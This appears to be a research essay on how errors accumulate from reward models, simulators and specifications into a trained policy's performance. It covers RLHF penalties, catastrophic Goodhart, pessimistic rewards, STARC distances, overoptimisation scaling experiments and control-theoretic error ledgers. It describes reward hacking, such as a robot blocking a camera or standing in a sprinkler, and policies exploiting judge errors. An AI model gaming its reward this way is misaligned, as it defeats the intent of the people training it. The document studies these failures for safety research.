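The KL penalty in RLHF compares the trained policy's actions with the base policy's in each situation. Over many time steps, small changes in the actions can lead to very different situations, much as a tolerance per time step accumulates over a run. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues' proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time acts almost the same as the base policy, but the patient's typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

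Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize the χ² divergence between occupancy measures, which they define as $\chi^2 = A_\pi - 1$. Suppose the model's rewards have correlation ρ > 0 with the true rewards under the base policy. Let G be the policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and $\hat G$ its gain in the model's reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$G \ge \frac1\rho\Big(\hat G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

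With ρ = 0.9 and $\hat G = 1$, the true gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.63 when the χ² divergence is 1. When the divergence is 10, the lower bound falls to −0.42, so the policy may be worse than the base policy. The theorem does not cover the camera example, where the correlation is −1 because the model's score is highest exactly where the true reward is lowest.

They tested the penalties in five environments, training each version five times. The table gives the median true reward, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands. In the gridworld, a robot gets proxy reward for watering tomatoes, but also for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there.

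| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy was much worse than the base policy. For the chatbot, penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are the same, since each response counts as a single choice. These results use the best β for each penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues could identify the best β because they knew the true reward, but an engineer who can't measure the true reward may choose a worse β.

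### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. If the model's reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward from the model with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to 0.

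For example, suppose the reference policy gets a score above t with probability 1/t². A new policy raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. These scores alone contribute at least t × 10/t = 10 to its average, whatever t is, but the KL divergence falls from about 0.08 at t = 1,000 to about 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000. Extremely rare responses can therefore raise the average score if the reward model overrates them enough.

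If the true reward has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly increase its average. The policy then gets an enormous score but is no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. By contrast, if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit.

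Capping the model's score prevents heavy tails but not the camera problem, which occurs even though no score exceeds 1. The harm also differs, because the heavy-tailed policy hardly changes its behaviour and fails to improve, while the robot changes its behaviour completely and loses almost everything.

To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two that judge chatbot responses. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot with the larger one. The distributions looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. This suggests that the models they tested don't have the problem, but their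 reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of the true reward, and they expect that real errors are not.

### Pessimistic estimates

Another approach is to lower the model's score wherever the data leave it uncertain. Suppose engineers have a pessimistic model $r_{\text{low}}$ that never exceeds the true reward, and the policy $\hat\pi$ has the highest total $J_{\text{low}}$ under it. Then

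$$J(\hat\pi) \ge J_{\text{low}}(\hat\pi) \ge J_{\text{low}}(\pi^*),$$

so the regret is at most $J(\pi^*) - J_{\text{low}}(\pi^*)$, which is the amount by which the pessimistic model underrates the best policy. Errors elsewhere no longer matter, because they can only make bad behaviour look worse. If the robot's engineers have few judgments of blocked-camera situations and know only that the reward there is between 0 and 1, the pessimistic score is 0 and the robot avoids them.

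*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives regret bounds for a pessimistic policy and for a policy that maximizes the reward model's score. The bound for the pessimistic policy depends on how well the data cover the best policy, while the bound for the maximizing policy depends on the worst coverage among the policies it might choose. The paper's pessimistic method requires knowing the size of the estimation error and the coverage of every candidate policy, which are hard to determine for a large system.

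Practical versions estimate the uncertainty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, found that reward models trained independently on the same preference data can disagree substantially. They penalize a policy for relying on responses where the estimates vary, and prove that this lowers the risk of ending up with a worse policy than the default. But disagreement does not reveal a fault that all the models share. For example, if they all score images from the same blocked camera, they may agree on the wrong answer. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic and then trains the policy without a divergence penalty. Its guarantee assumes that the model can represent the true reward function.

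### Distances between reward functions

The error can also be large even when the ranking of policies is unchanged. Doubling every reward preserves the ranking, as does adding the φ-based terms from the 1999 theorem. A useful distance between reward functions should ignore such changes.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance between reward functions called EPIC. If a policy is optimal for reward function B, the EPIC distance between A and B gives an upper bound on its regret under reward function A. This bound tends to 0 as the distance does.

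*STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances with stronger guarantees. Its bound covers any change of policy that the second reward function favours, even if neither policy is optimal. STARC distances also give a lower bound on the worst-case regret, so a large distance always means some change of policy would do real harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains the calculation, which removes the parts of each reward function that don't affect the ranking of policies, scales both functions to length 1, and then takes half the distance between them. A result of 0 means the two functions rank policies in the same order, 1 means they rank them in the opposite order, and almost all pairs of reward functions are near 0.5.

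Suppose a policy makes a single choice among 1,000 equally common options, one of which is to block the camera. Removing the irrelevant part of a reward then means subtracting its average. The true reward is lower for blocking the camera than for the other options, which are all equal. The model's reward is higher for blocking the camera and also equal for the rest. After scaling, the two rewards are exact opposites, so their STARC distance is 1, the maximum, even though the average error is 0.001. The model does rank all policies in the opposite order, because it gives a higher score to policies that block the camera more often.

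STARC distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from the first reward function to the last is at most the sum of the distances between successive ones. The regret bound then applies once, to that sum. Measured regrets can't be combined this way. Suppose two routes have the following rewards under three successive reward functions.

| Route | $r_0$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
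| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

The best route for $r_1$ is A, which has no regret under $r_0$. The best route for $r_2$ is B, which has a regret of only 0.01 under $r_1$ but a regret of 1 under $r_0$. The STARC distance is 0 between $r_0$ and $r_1$ and 1 between $r_1$ and $r_2$, so the sum of the distances does reveal the problem.

Every link in such a chain has to use the same STARC distance, including the same transition probabilities and discount factor. Calculating a reward model's distance from the true reward function also requires that function, which nobody has when it exists only in people's judgments. In that case, engineers can use STARC to compare a reward model with a smaller copy, but not with what people want.

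### Overoptimisation experiments

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. Human judgments are too expensive to collect for every policy, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of annotators and trained other reward models on its preference labels. According to Aouad and colleagues, the gold reward at first rose like the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, then fell beyond some point. Gao and his co-authors also varied the amount of preference data, but found no equally clear law for its effect.

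Aouad and colleagues looked for that law with newer models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the models trained on its preferences have 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-N, and recorded the highest average gold reward across values of N.

Their theory treats the responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. It predicts that the largest possible gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

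$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}},$$

where K is the limit on KL divergence. Raising K beyond about ln M therefore risks overoptimisation without any further gain in the bound. The dependence on data is very weak. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises by only 40%, and doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons.

For the smallest model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for M itself. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from $\sqrt{\ln M}$ with this model's data, but $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit better in tests on the two larger models. The pattern persisted when noise reversed about a third of the preferences. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training policies, and they leave tests with human preferences to future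 work.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. They first trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to tell which story they preferred. They then used the gold judge's labels on other pairs to train smaller judges, whose preferences they used to train the policies. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict.

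At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of stories. Yet the gold judge preferred the policies trained by the verdict-only judges in seven of eight comparisons. The average gap at the policies' best points was 126 Elo, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of direct comparisons. Resampling the comparisons gave intervals for the gap that were entirely above zero in five of the eight cases. One reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 79.2% to 82.3% during its training, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

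We would expect this from a change of measure. Agreement on a fixed set of stories measures how often a judge is wrong on those stories, but training moves the policy towards stories on which the judge may be wrong more often. One policy trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training.

Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and that the gold judge gives only verdicts, so it may favour judges of the same kind. When they asked another large model to compare the policies' outputs, it preferred those from policies with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm an advantage. In one setting, the best policy with a verdict-only judge began 94% of its outputs with the same line, despite its high gold rating.

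### Measuring several links

The creative-writing experiment comes closest to measuring a chain, because it runs from readers' votes to a gold judge, a smaller judge and finally a policy. Raychev and colleagues report figures for each link. The gold judge agrees with the votes on 79% of pairs, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agrees with the gold judge on about 83%.

Both figures are for the same validation stories, so by the union bound the smaller judge disagrees with the votes on at most about 21% + 17% = 38% of the pairs. This bound doesn't cover the stories that the policy writes. Readers never voted on those, so even the gold judge's accuracy on them is unknown.

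Work on other multi-stage systems points to the same gap. *PARM* (2026) studies language models that solve optimisation problems in several stages, and notes that improving the output of individual stages with a reward model doesn't guarantee a better final result. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that many training pipelines treat the preference data and the judge as fixed, although the policy's outputs keep changing. No study yet seems to have measured the error end to end, by having people judge the final policy's behaviour and comparing the total loss with the errors of the separate links.

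## Bounding the error of a whole chain

Without an end-to-end measurement, engineers have to calculate a bound for the whole chain from bounds on its links. Control engineers have worked on this problem for years. They often design a controller on a simplified model, because the detailed one has too many states to search, and then need to know how well it will work on the detailed one. *Verification of General Markov Decision Processes by Approximate Similarity Relations* (Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate, 2017) gives a method for transferring the controller to the detailed model and bounding the resulting loss in performance.

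### Two kinds of deviation

The method allows the outputs of the two models, such as room temperatures, to differ by up to ε. It also allows the models to separate completely with probability up to δ at each time step. This δ works like the tolerance in ε-bisimulation and differs from the probability that a statistical estimate is wrong.

An engineer has to find a relation between the states $\hat x$ of the simplified model and the states $x$ of the detailed one. Whenever two states are related, two conditions must hold:

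- Their outputs are at most ε apart.
- For every action in the simplified model, an interface function gives an action for the detailed model. One can then draw the two next states jointly, each from its own correct distribution, so that they are related again with probability at least 1 − δ.

The finished controller contains a copy of the simplified model. At each time step it looks up the policy's action for the copy, converts it with the interface function, observes the real next state, and draws a matching next state for the copy. If the two states are no longer related, it switches to a recovery policy. Any recovery policy works, because every such run counts as a failure in the proof.

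Let A be the set of output sequences that meet the specification, and $A_{-\varepsilon}$ the set of those that would still meet it if every output moved by up to ε. If the two models start in related states, then over N transitions

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{detailed}}(A) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\text{simplified}}(A_{-\varepsilon}) - \big(1-(1-\delta)^N\big).$$

The output deviation ε makes the specification stricter, and δ lowers the guaranteed probability of satisfaction. Only the loss from δ grows with the horizon, because the relation keeps the outputs within ε of each other at every time step as long as the models remain related.

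Both deviations add along a chain. If one link has deviations $(\varepsilon_a, \delta_a)$ and the next has $(\varepsilon_b, \delta_b)$, the combined link has $(\varepsilon_a+\varepsilon_b,\ \delta_a+\delta_b)$. Haesaert and colleagues illustrate this by using two links to remove the noise from a model. Suppose a room keeps 80% of any temperature difference from one time step to the next, and random disturbances stay within 0.1 degrees 99% of the time. Cutting off the larger disturbances gives a link with deviations (0, 0.01). The second link removes the remaining noise. A difference of e between the two models' temperatures then becomes at most 0.8e + 0.1 at the next time step, so a difference that starts below 0.5 never exceeds 0.5, and this link has deviations (0.5, 0). The noiseless model therefore approximates the original with deviations (0.5, 0.01).

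### Subtracting δ at every time step

For long runs, the term $1-(1-\delta)^N$ approaches 1 and the bound becomes useless. Haesaert and Soudjani (2018) avoid this in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* by including δ when they calculate the policy. They consider specifications that a run can satisfy in finite time, such as "reach the depot without colliding on the way", with or without a deadline.

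The usual calculation works backwards. Let $V_k(x)$ be the best probability of success from state x within k time steps, with a value of 1 once the run has succeeded. The robust version subtracts δ in each round and never goes below 0:

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \max_u \; \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[V_k(x') \mid x,u] - \delta\big).$$

The subtraction covers the worst case, in which the models separate with probability δ and a run that would have succeeded fails. To account for the output deviation, the calculation gives any output within ε of the edge of the depot whichever label is worse for the robot.

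For example, a robot waits for a lift that arrives with probability 0.1 at each time step, and δ is 0.001. The value satisfies V = 0.1 + 0.9V − 0.001, so V = 0.99. The formula for a fixed N gives at most about 0.947, at N = 45, and falls to 0.37 at N = 1,000. The robust calculation gives a better bound because it stops subtracting δ once the lift has arrived. Haesaert and Soudjani prove that the loss is at most δ times the average time to success. The earlier bound for runs without a fixed length has the same product of error and duration.

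### Many components at once

Systems with several components add another source of error. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, consider agents that move independently but share a specification. If agent i has deviations $(\varepsilon_i, \delta_i)$, the whole group has

$$\varepsilon = \max_i \varepsilon_i, \qquad \delta = 1-\prod_i (1-\delta_i).$$

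The output deviation is a maximum because the group's distance is that of its worst agent. The probability deviation grows with the number of agents. In one test with two agents, each $\delta_i$ is 0.002, which gives 0.004 for the pair. Twenty such agents would have a $\delta$ of about 0.039 per time step, so a task that takes ten time steps on average could lose up to 0.39 in probability.

Wang and colleagues mainly address the size of the calculation. For twenty agents with 100 grid cells each, a table of all joint states would take $2.4 \times 10^{41}$ bytes. They instead store the value function as a sum of products with one factor per agent, which takes less than 8 megabytes. In this format, subtracting each agent's δ at every time step is more conservative than correcting the final probability, because the subtraction applies to every product and every state.

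In *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026) study systems whose components influence one another, such as rooms that exchange heat. They relate the noisy system to a noiseless one, relate that to a finite model built from separate models of the rooms, and combine the two relations by transitivity. The standard method, which builds a single model of the whole system, failed to converge beyond ten rooms, while theirs still worked with fourteen. Their relation also holds in both directions, whereas with a one-way simulation, failing to find a controller for the finite model does not prove that the real system has none.

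Their error bound for the noise limits an average (of the distance or one of its powers), so it must be converted to a probability before it can be added to other probabilities. By Markov's inequality, if the average distance is 0.05 degrees at any given time, the probability that the temperatures differ by 0.5 degrees or more at that time is at most 0.1. For models with unknown parameters, *Correct-by-Design Control of Parametric Stochastic Systems* (2022) introduces a similar relation, proves that it is transitive, and uses the same kind of robust calculation.

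### The numbers for an office building

Haesaert and colleagues tested the 2017 method on an office whose temperature depends on its heater, the weather, the sun and the heat from about ten people. The specification requires the air temperature to stay within 0.5 degrees of its normal value for 30 minutes, or six time steps. Their detailed model has five variables. They built four simpler models and calculated ε for each at several values of δ. At δ = 0.01, ε was 0.98, 0.20, 1.58 and 0.42 degrees. The models with ε of 0.98 and 1.58 can't be used for this specification, because narrowing a band of ±0.5 degrees by that much leaves nothing.

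They chose the model with ε = 0.2014, which narrows the band to ±0.2986 degrees. For this model, setting δ = 0.1 would have reduced ε to 0.153 but raised the probability lost over six time steps to 0.47. Setting δ = 0.001 would have reduced that loss to 0.006 but raised ε to 0.238.

A computer then divided the simplified model's states into a grid of 26 million points and searched for the best policy. The table shows how the guarantee shrinks when it is applied back to the detailed model.

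| Stage | Probability of meeting the specification |
|---|---|
| Grid, narrowed band | 0.8412 |
| Simplified model, after subtracting 0.0983 for the grid | at least 0.7429 |
| Detailed model, after subtracting 0.0585 for δ | at least 0.6844 |
| Detailed model, in 100,000 simulated runs | 0.999 |

The proven bound allows a failure probability of 0.3156, about 300 times the observed rate. Half of it comes from the narrowed band. In the simulations, the detailed model left the real band in only 0.1% of runs, but it left the narrowed band in 14%, all of which must be counted as failures in the proof. The deduction for the grid was also much larger than necessary, since the simplified model stayed within the narrowed band in 85.8% of simulated runs.

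The first link in the chain is from the building to the five-variable model. Both the proof and the simulations start after that link, so neither 0.6844 nor 0.999 is a measurement of the building.

### A ledger for the warehouse robot

A chain that includes a learned reward model needs a longer calculation. Suppose the specification is "reach the depot without colliding on the way", and the aim is to bound how far the trained policy's probability of success falls below the best possible. Every term in the calculation must then be in units of that probability.

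The engineers add a deadline of 100 time steps, which lowers the best policy's probability of success by at most 0.01. They train in a simulator whose transition probabilities are within total variation distance 10⁻⁴ of the real ones in every situation. A learned reward model gives each complete run a score between 0 and 1, estimating whether it met the specification with the deadline. The model's average error on the data is 10⁻³, and the coverage coefficient is 20 for both the trained policy and the best one. Training stops within 0.01 of the highest possible average score.

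| Source of error | Error for one policy | Times counted | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Simulator | 100 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Reward model | 20 × 10⁻³ = 0.02 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Training | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.08 |

The errors from the simulator and the reward model each appear twice in the bound, once for the trained policy and once for the best one, as in the earlier regret bounds. The error from the deadline appears only once. The deadline can make the best policy look worse than it is, but it can't make the trained policy look better, because any run that meets the deadline also meets the original specification. The training error appears once because it is already a difference between two policies.

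Three of these figures, the simulator's accuracy, the reward model's average error and the training error, come from statistical estimates that each fail with probability 0.01. By the rule for combining tolerances with failure probabilities, the trained policy is within 0.08 of the best with probability at least 97%. The failure probabilities do not double, because an estimate for the simulator or the reward model, if correct, holds for both policies. The average shortfall over all outcomes is at most 0.97 × 0.08 + 0.03 × 1, or about 0.108.

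If the best policy succeeds with probability 0.97, the trained one succeeds with probability at least 0.89. But the best policy's success probability may be unknown. An engineer who only needs a lower bound for the trained policy can take its average score in the simulator and subtract 0.01 for the simulator and 0.02 for the reward model. A score of 0.95 gives a lower bound of 0.92. These errors are not doubled, because the calculation concerns a single policy, and the entries for the deadline and training are not needed.

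If the coverage coefficient is 1,000, the reward model's error for one policy can be as large as 1,000 × 10⁻³ = 1. The bound counts this error twice, which raises the total to 2.04. A probability can't fall by more than 1, so the bound is vacuous. It is still vacuous, at 1.06, if the coefficient rises to 1,000 only for the trained policy and stays at 20 for the best one. If the two coefficients are equal, the bound becomes vacuous when they reach 480.

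Whole runs can easily reach such coefficients. If the data came from another policy in the same simulator, the ratio for a run is the product of the ratios between the two policies' probabilities for each of its 100 actions. This product is about 19 if every action is 3% more likely than under the policy that produced the data, and over 1,000 if every action is 7.2% more likely.

To get back to a total of 0.08, the engineers would have to reduce the reward model's average error to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Showing with 99% confidence that the error is that low takes about 230,000 test runs without a scoring error, compared with about 4,600 for an error of 10⁻³.

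### Slack and error budgets

One way to absorb the total error is to leave slack in the specification. If the warehouse's owner needs a success probability of 0.85 and the best policy can reach 0.97, a loss of 0.08 is acceptable. For output deviations, the engineer can aim for a stricter target than necessary, as in the office. But this requires a policy that can meet the stricter target, and for two of the four office models the stricter target band was empty. Slack also does not help with some targets, such as "never collide", where an arbitrarily small error in the estimated transition probabilities can lead to a policy that is certain to collide.

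An error budget divides an acceptable total error among the links. Equal shares rarely minimize the work needed to meet the budget. In the ledger, the simulator's error per time step has a weight of 200 (100 time steps, counted twice), while the reward model's average error has a weight of 40. Suppose that reducing either error to e takes 1/e units of work. The ledger's errors of 10⁻⁴ for the simulator and 10⁻³ for the reward model then require 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 units. Raising the simulator's error to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ and lowering the reward model's to 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ would keep their combined contribution at 0.06 but require about 7,000 units. In general, if reducing a link's error to e takes c/e units of work, where c may differ between links, each link's share of the budget should be proportional to the square root of the product of c and the link's weight.

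This division requires known weights. The coverage coefficient depends on a policy that does not exist when the engineers set the budget, so they have to guess the coefficient or restrict training to keep it small. If any link has no finite gain, no division will work.

### Correcting against the original

Engineers can also compare later objects with the original specification and correct the difference. In Haesaert and colleagues' method, the interface function does this within a run by steering the detailed system back towards the simplified one. In an example by Haesaert and Soudjani, a robot's controller adds the gap between the robot's position and the simplified model's position to its next action. This cancels the previous error, so the positions stay within ε = 0.6 of each other with δ = 0, however long the robot drives.

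In another example, a two-zone building with ε = 0.16 and δ = 0.073, the controller reset its copy of the simplified model each time the states separated. The theory allows about 15 separations on average in 200 time steps, and the simulation had 4.

To correct errors across the whole chain, people could watch the trained robot, mark runs that violate the original specification, and use those runs to repair the reward model. This changes the coverage problem because the new data come from the policy that exploits the reward model's errors. But the correction can only be as accurate as the people's judgments, and it comes too late for an irreversible accident. Each repair also produces a new policy, which needs new data.

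### Testing the final policy

The ledger adds the worst case of every link, although the worst cases may not occur together. Testing the finished policy measures their combined effect. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 independent trips in the real warehouse and 970 meet the specification. By Hoeffding's inequality, the policy's true probability of success is at least 0.92 with 99% confidence. This bound doesn't require a coverage coefficient or a bound on the simulator, and its only failure probability is the remaining 1%.

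But the test applies to one policy under the conditions of those trips. It does not show whether a better policy exists, and the engineers have to repeat it if they change the policy or people start to use the warehouse differently. Testing for rare events also takes many trips. To show that the collision probability per trip is below one in a million with 99% confidence, the robot would have to complete 4.6 million trips without a collision. A calculated bound can cover such events before the robot has moved, if its assumptions are correct. Engineers can also use the separate entries to find which link to improve, while a failed test may leave the cause unclear.

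A simulated test leaves out even more. The 100,000 runs for the office show that the proof was far too pessimistic about the five-variable model, but a mistake in that model would affect every run. Someone also has to decide whether each run succeeded, which for the full chain means comparing it with what people wanted.

### The link without a distance

The ledger starts with a written specification, so it leaves out the earlier link from human values to that specification. There is no agreed distance for that link. The triangle inequality requires a distance for every link, so the total from values to policy is undefined.

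One could try to define a distance by having a panel judge recorded runs and counting how often its verdicts differ from the specification's. Suppose they differ on 1% of the runs. This error again depends on which runs occur, and it can affect both the trained policy and the best one. With a coverage coefficient of 20, it would add 2 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.4 to the ledger, five times as much as all the other entries combined.

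The distance would also depend on the panel. If warehouse staff disagree with the specification on 20% of runs and managers on 1%, choosing one group's distance or averaging the two is a value judgment. Panel members may also approve a run because they do not understand what the robot did.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* avoids needing the missing distance by making its guarantees relative to a stated specification and a model of the world. The first link remains unmeasured, but people can read the specification and argue about it. The specification also doesn't have to be a full account of human values. If the only concern is collisions, it has to rule out the collisions that matter and can leave out everything else people want from the robot.

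The programme also permits a probability distribution over specifications. For example, if engineers assign 90% probability to one reading of "safe" and 10% to a stricter one, and the policy meets them with probabilities of 99% and 70%, the weighted average is 96.1%. But this figure depends on the engineers' beliefs and doesn't account for any harm that both readings omit.

The strength of such a guarantee also depends on the world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but not to describe the world completely. Where feasible, the model should do this by allowing for more outcomes than can really happen. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach as a research priority but describes such models as still challenging to build.

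In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) argues that safety cannot be inferred from a world model's predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory, prediction or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. The ledger has the same weakness. It assumes that the simulator is accurate to 10⁻⁴ in every situation, but a test on recorded data would establish only its average accuracy. If the trained policy visits poorly modelled situations 20 times as often as they appear in the data, the simulator's error for that policy can rise from 0.01 to 0.2.

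*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse. The agent would measure the error between the two and correct departures from the specification as its environment changes. The paper cites earlier methods for learning world models with measurable abstraction error, but the combined system is still a research goal.

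The Singapore Consensus points out that a guarantee can also cover only part of a system. A warehouse operator could verify that a robot's emergency brake stops it within half a metre whenever a sensor detects a person, whatever the policy does. The proof would depend on the sensor, the brake and the floor. It would need no reward model or coverage coefficient, but it would not show that the robot delivers parcels.
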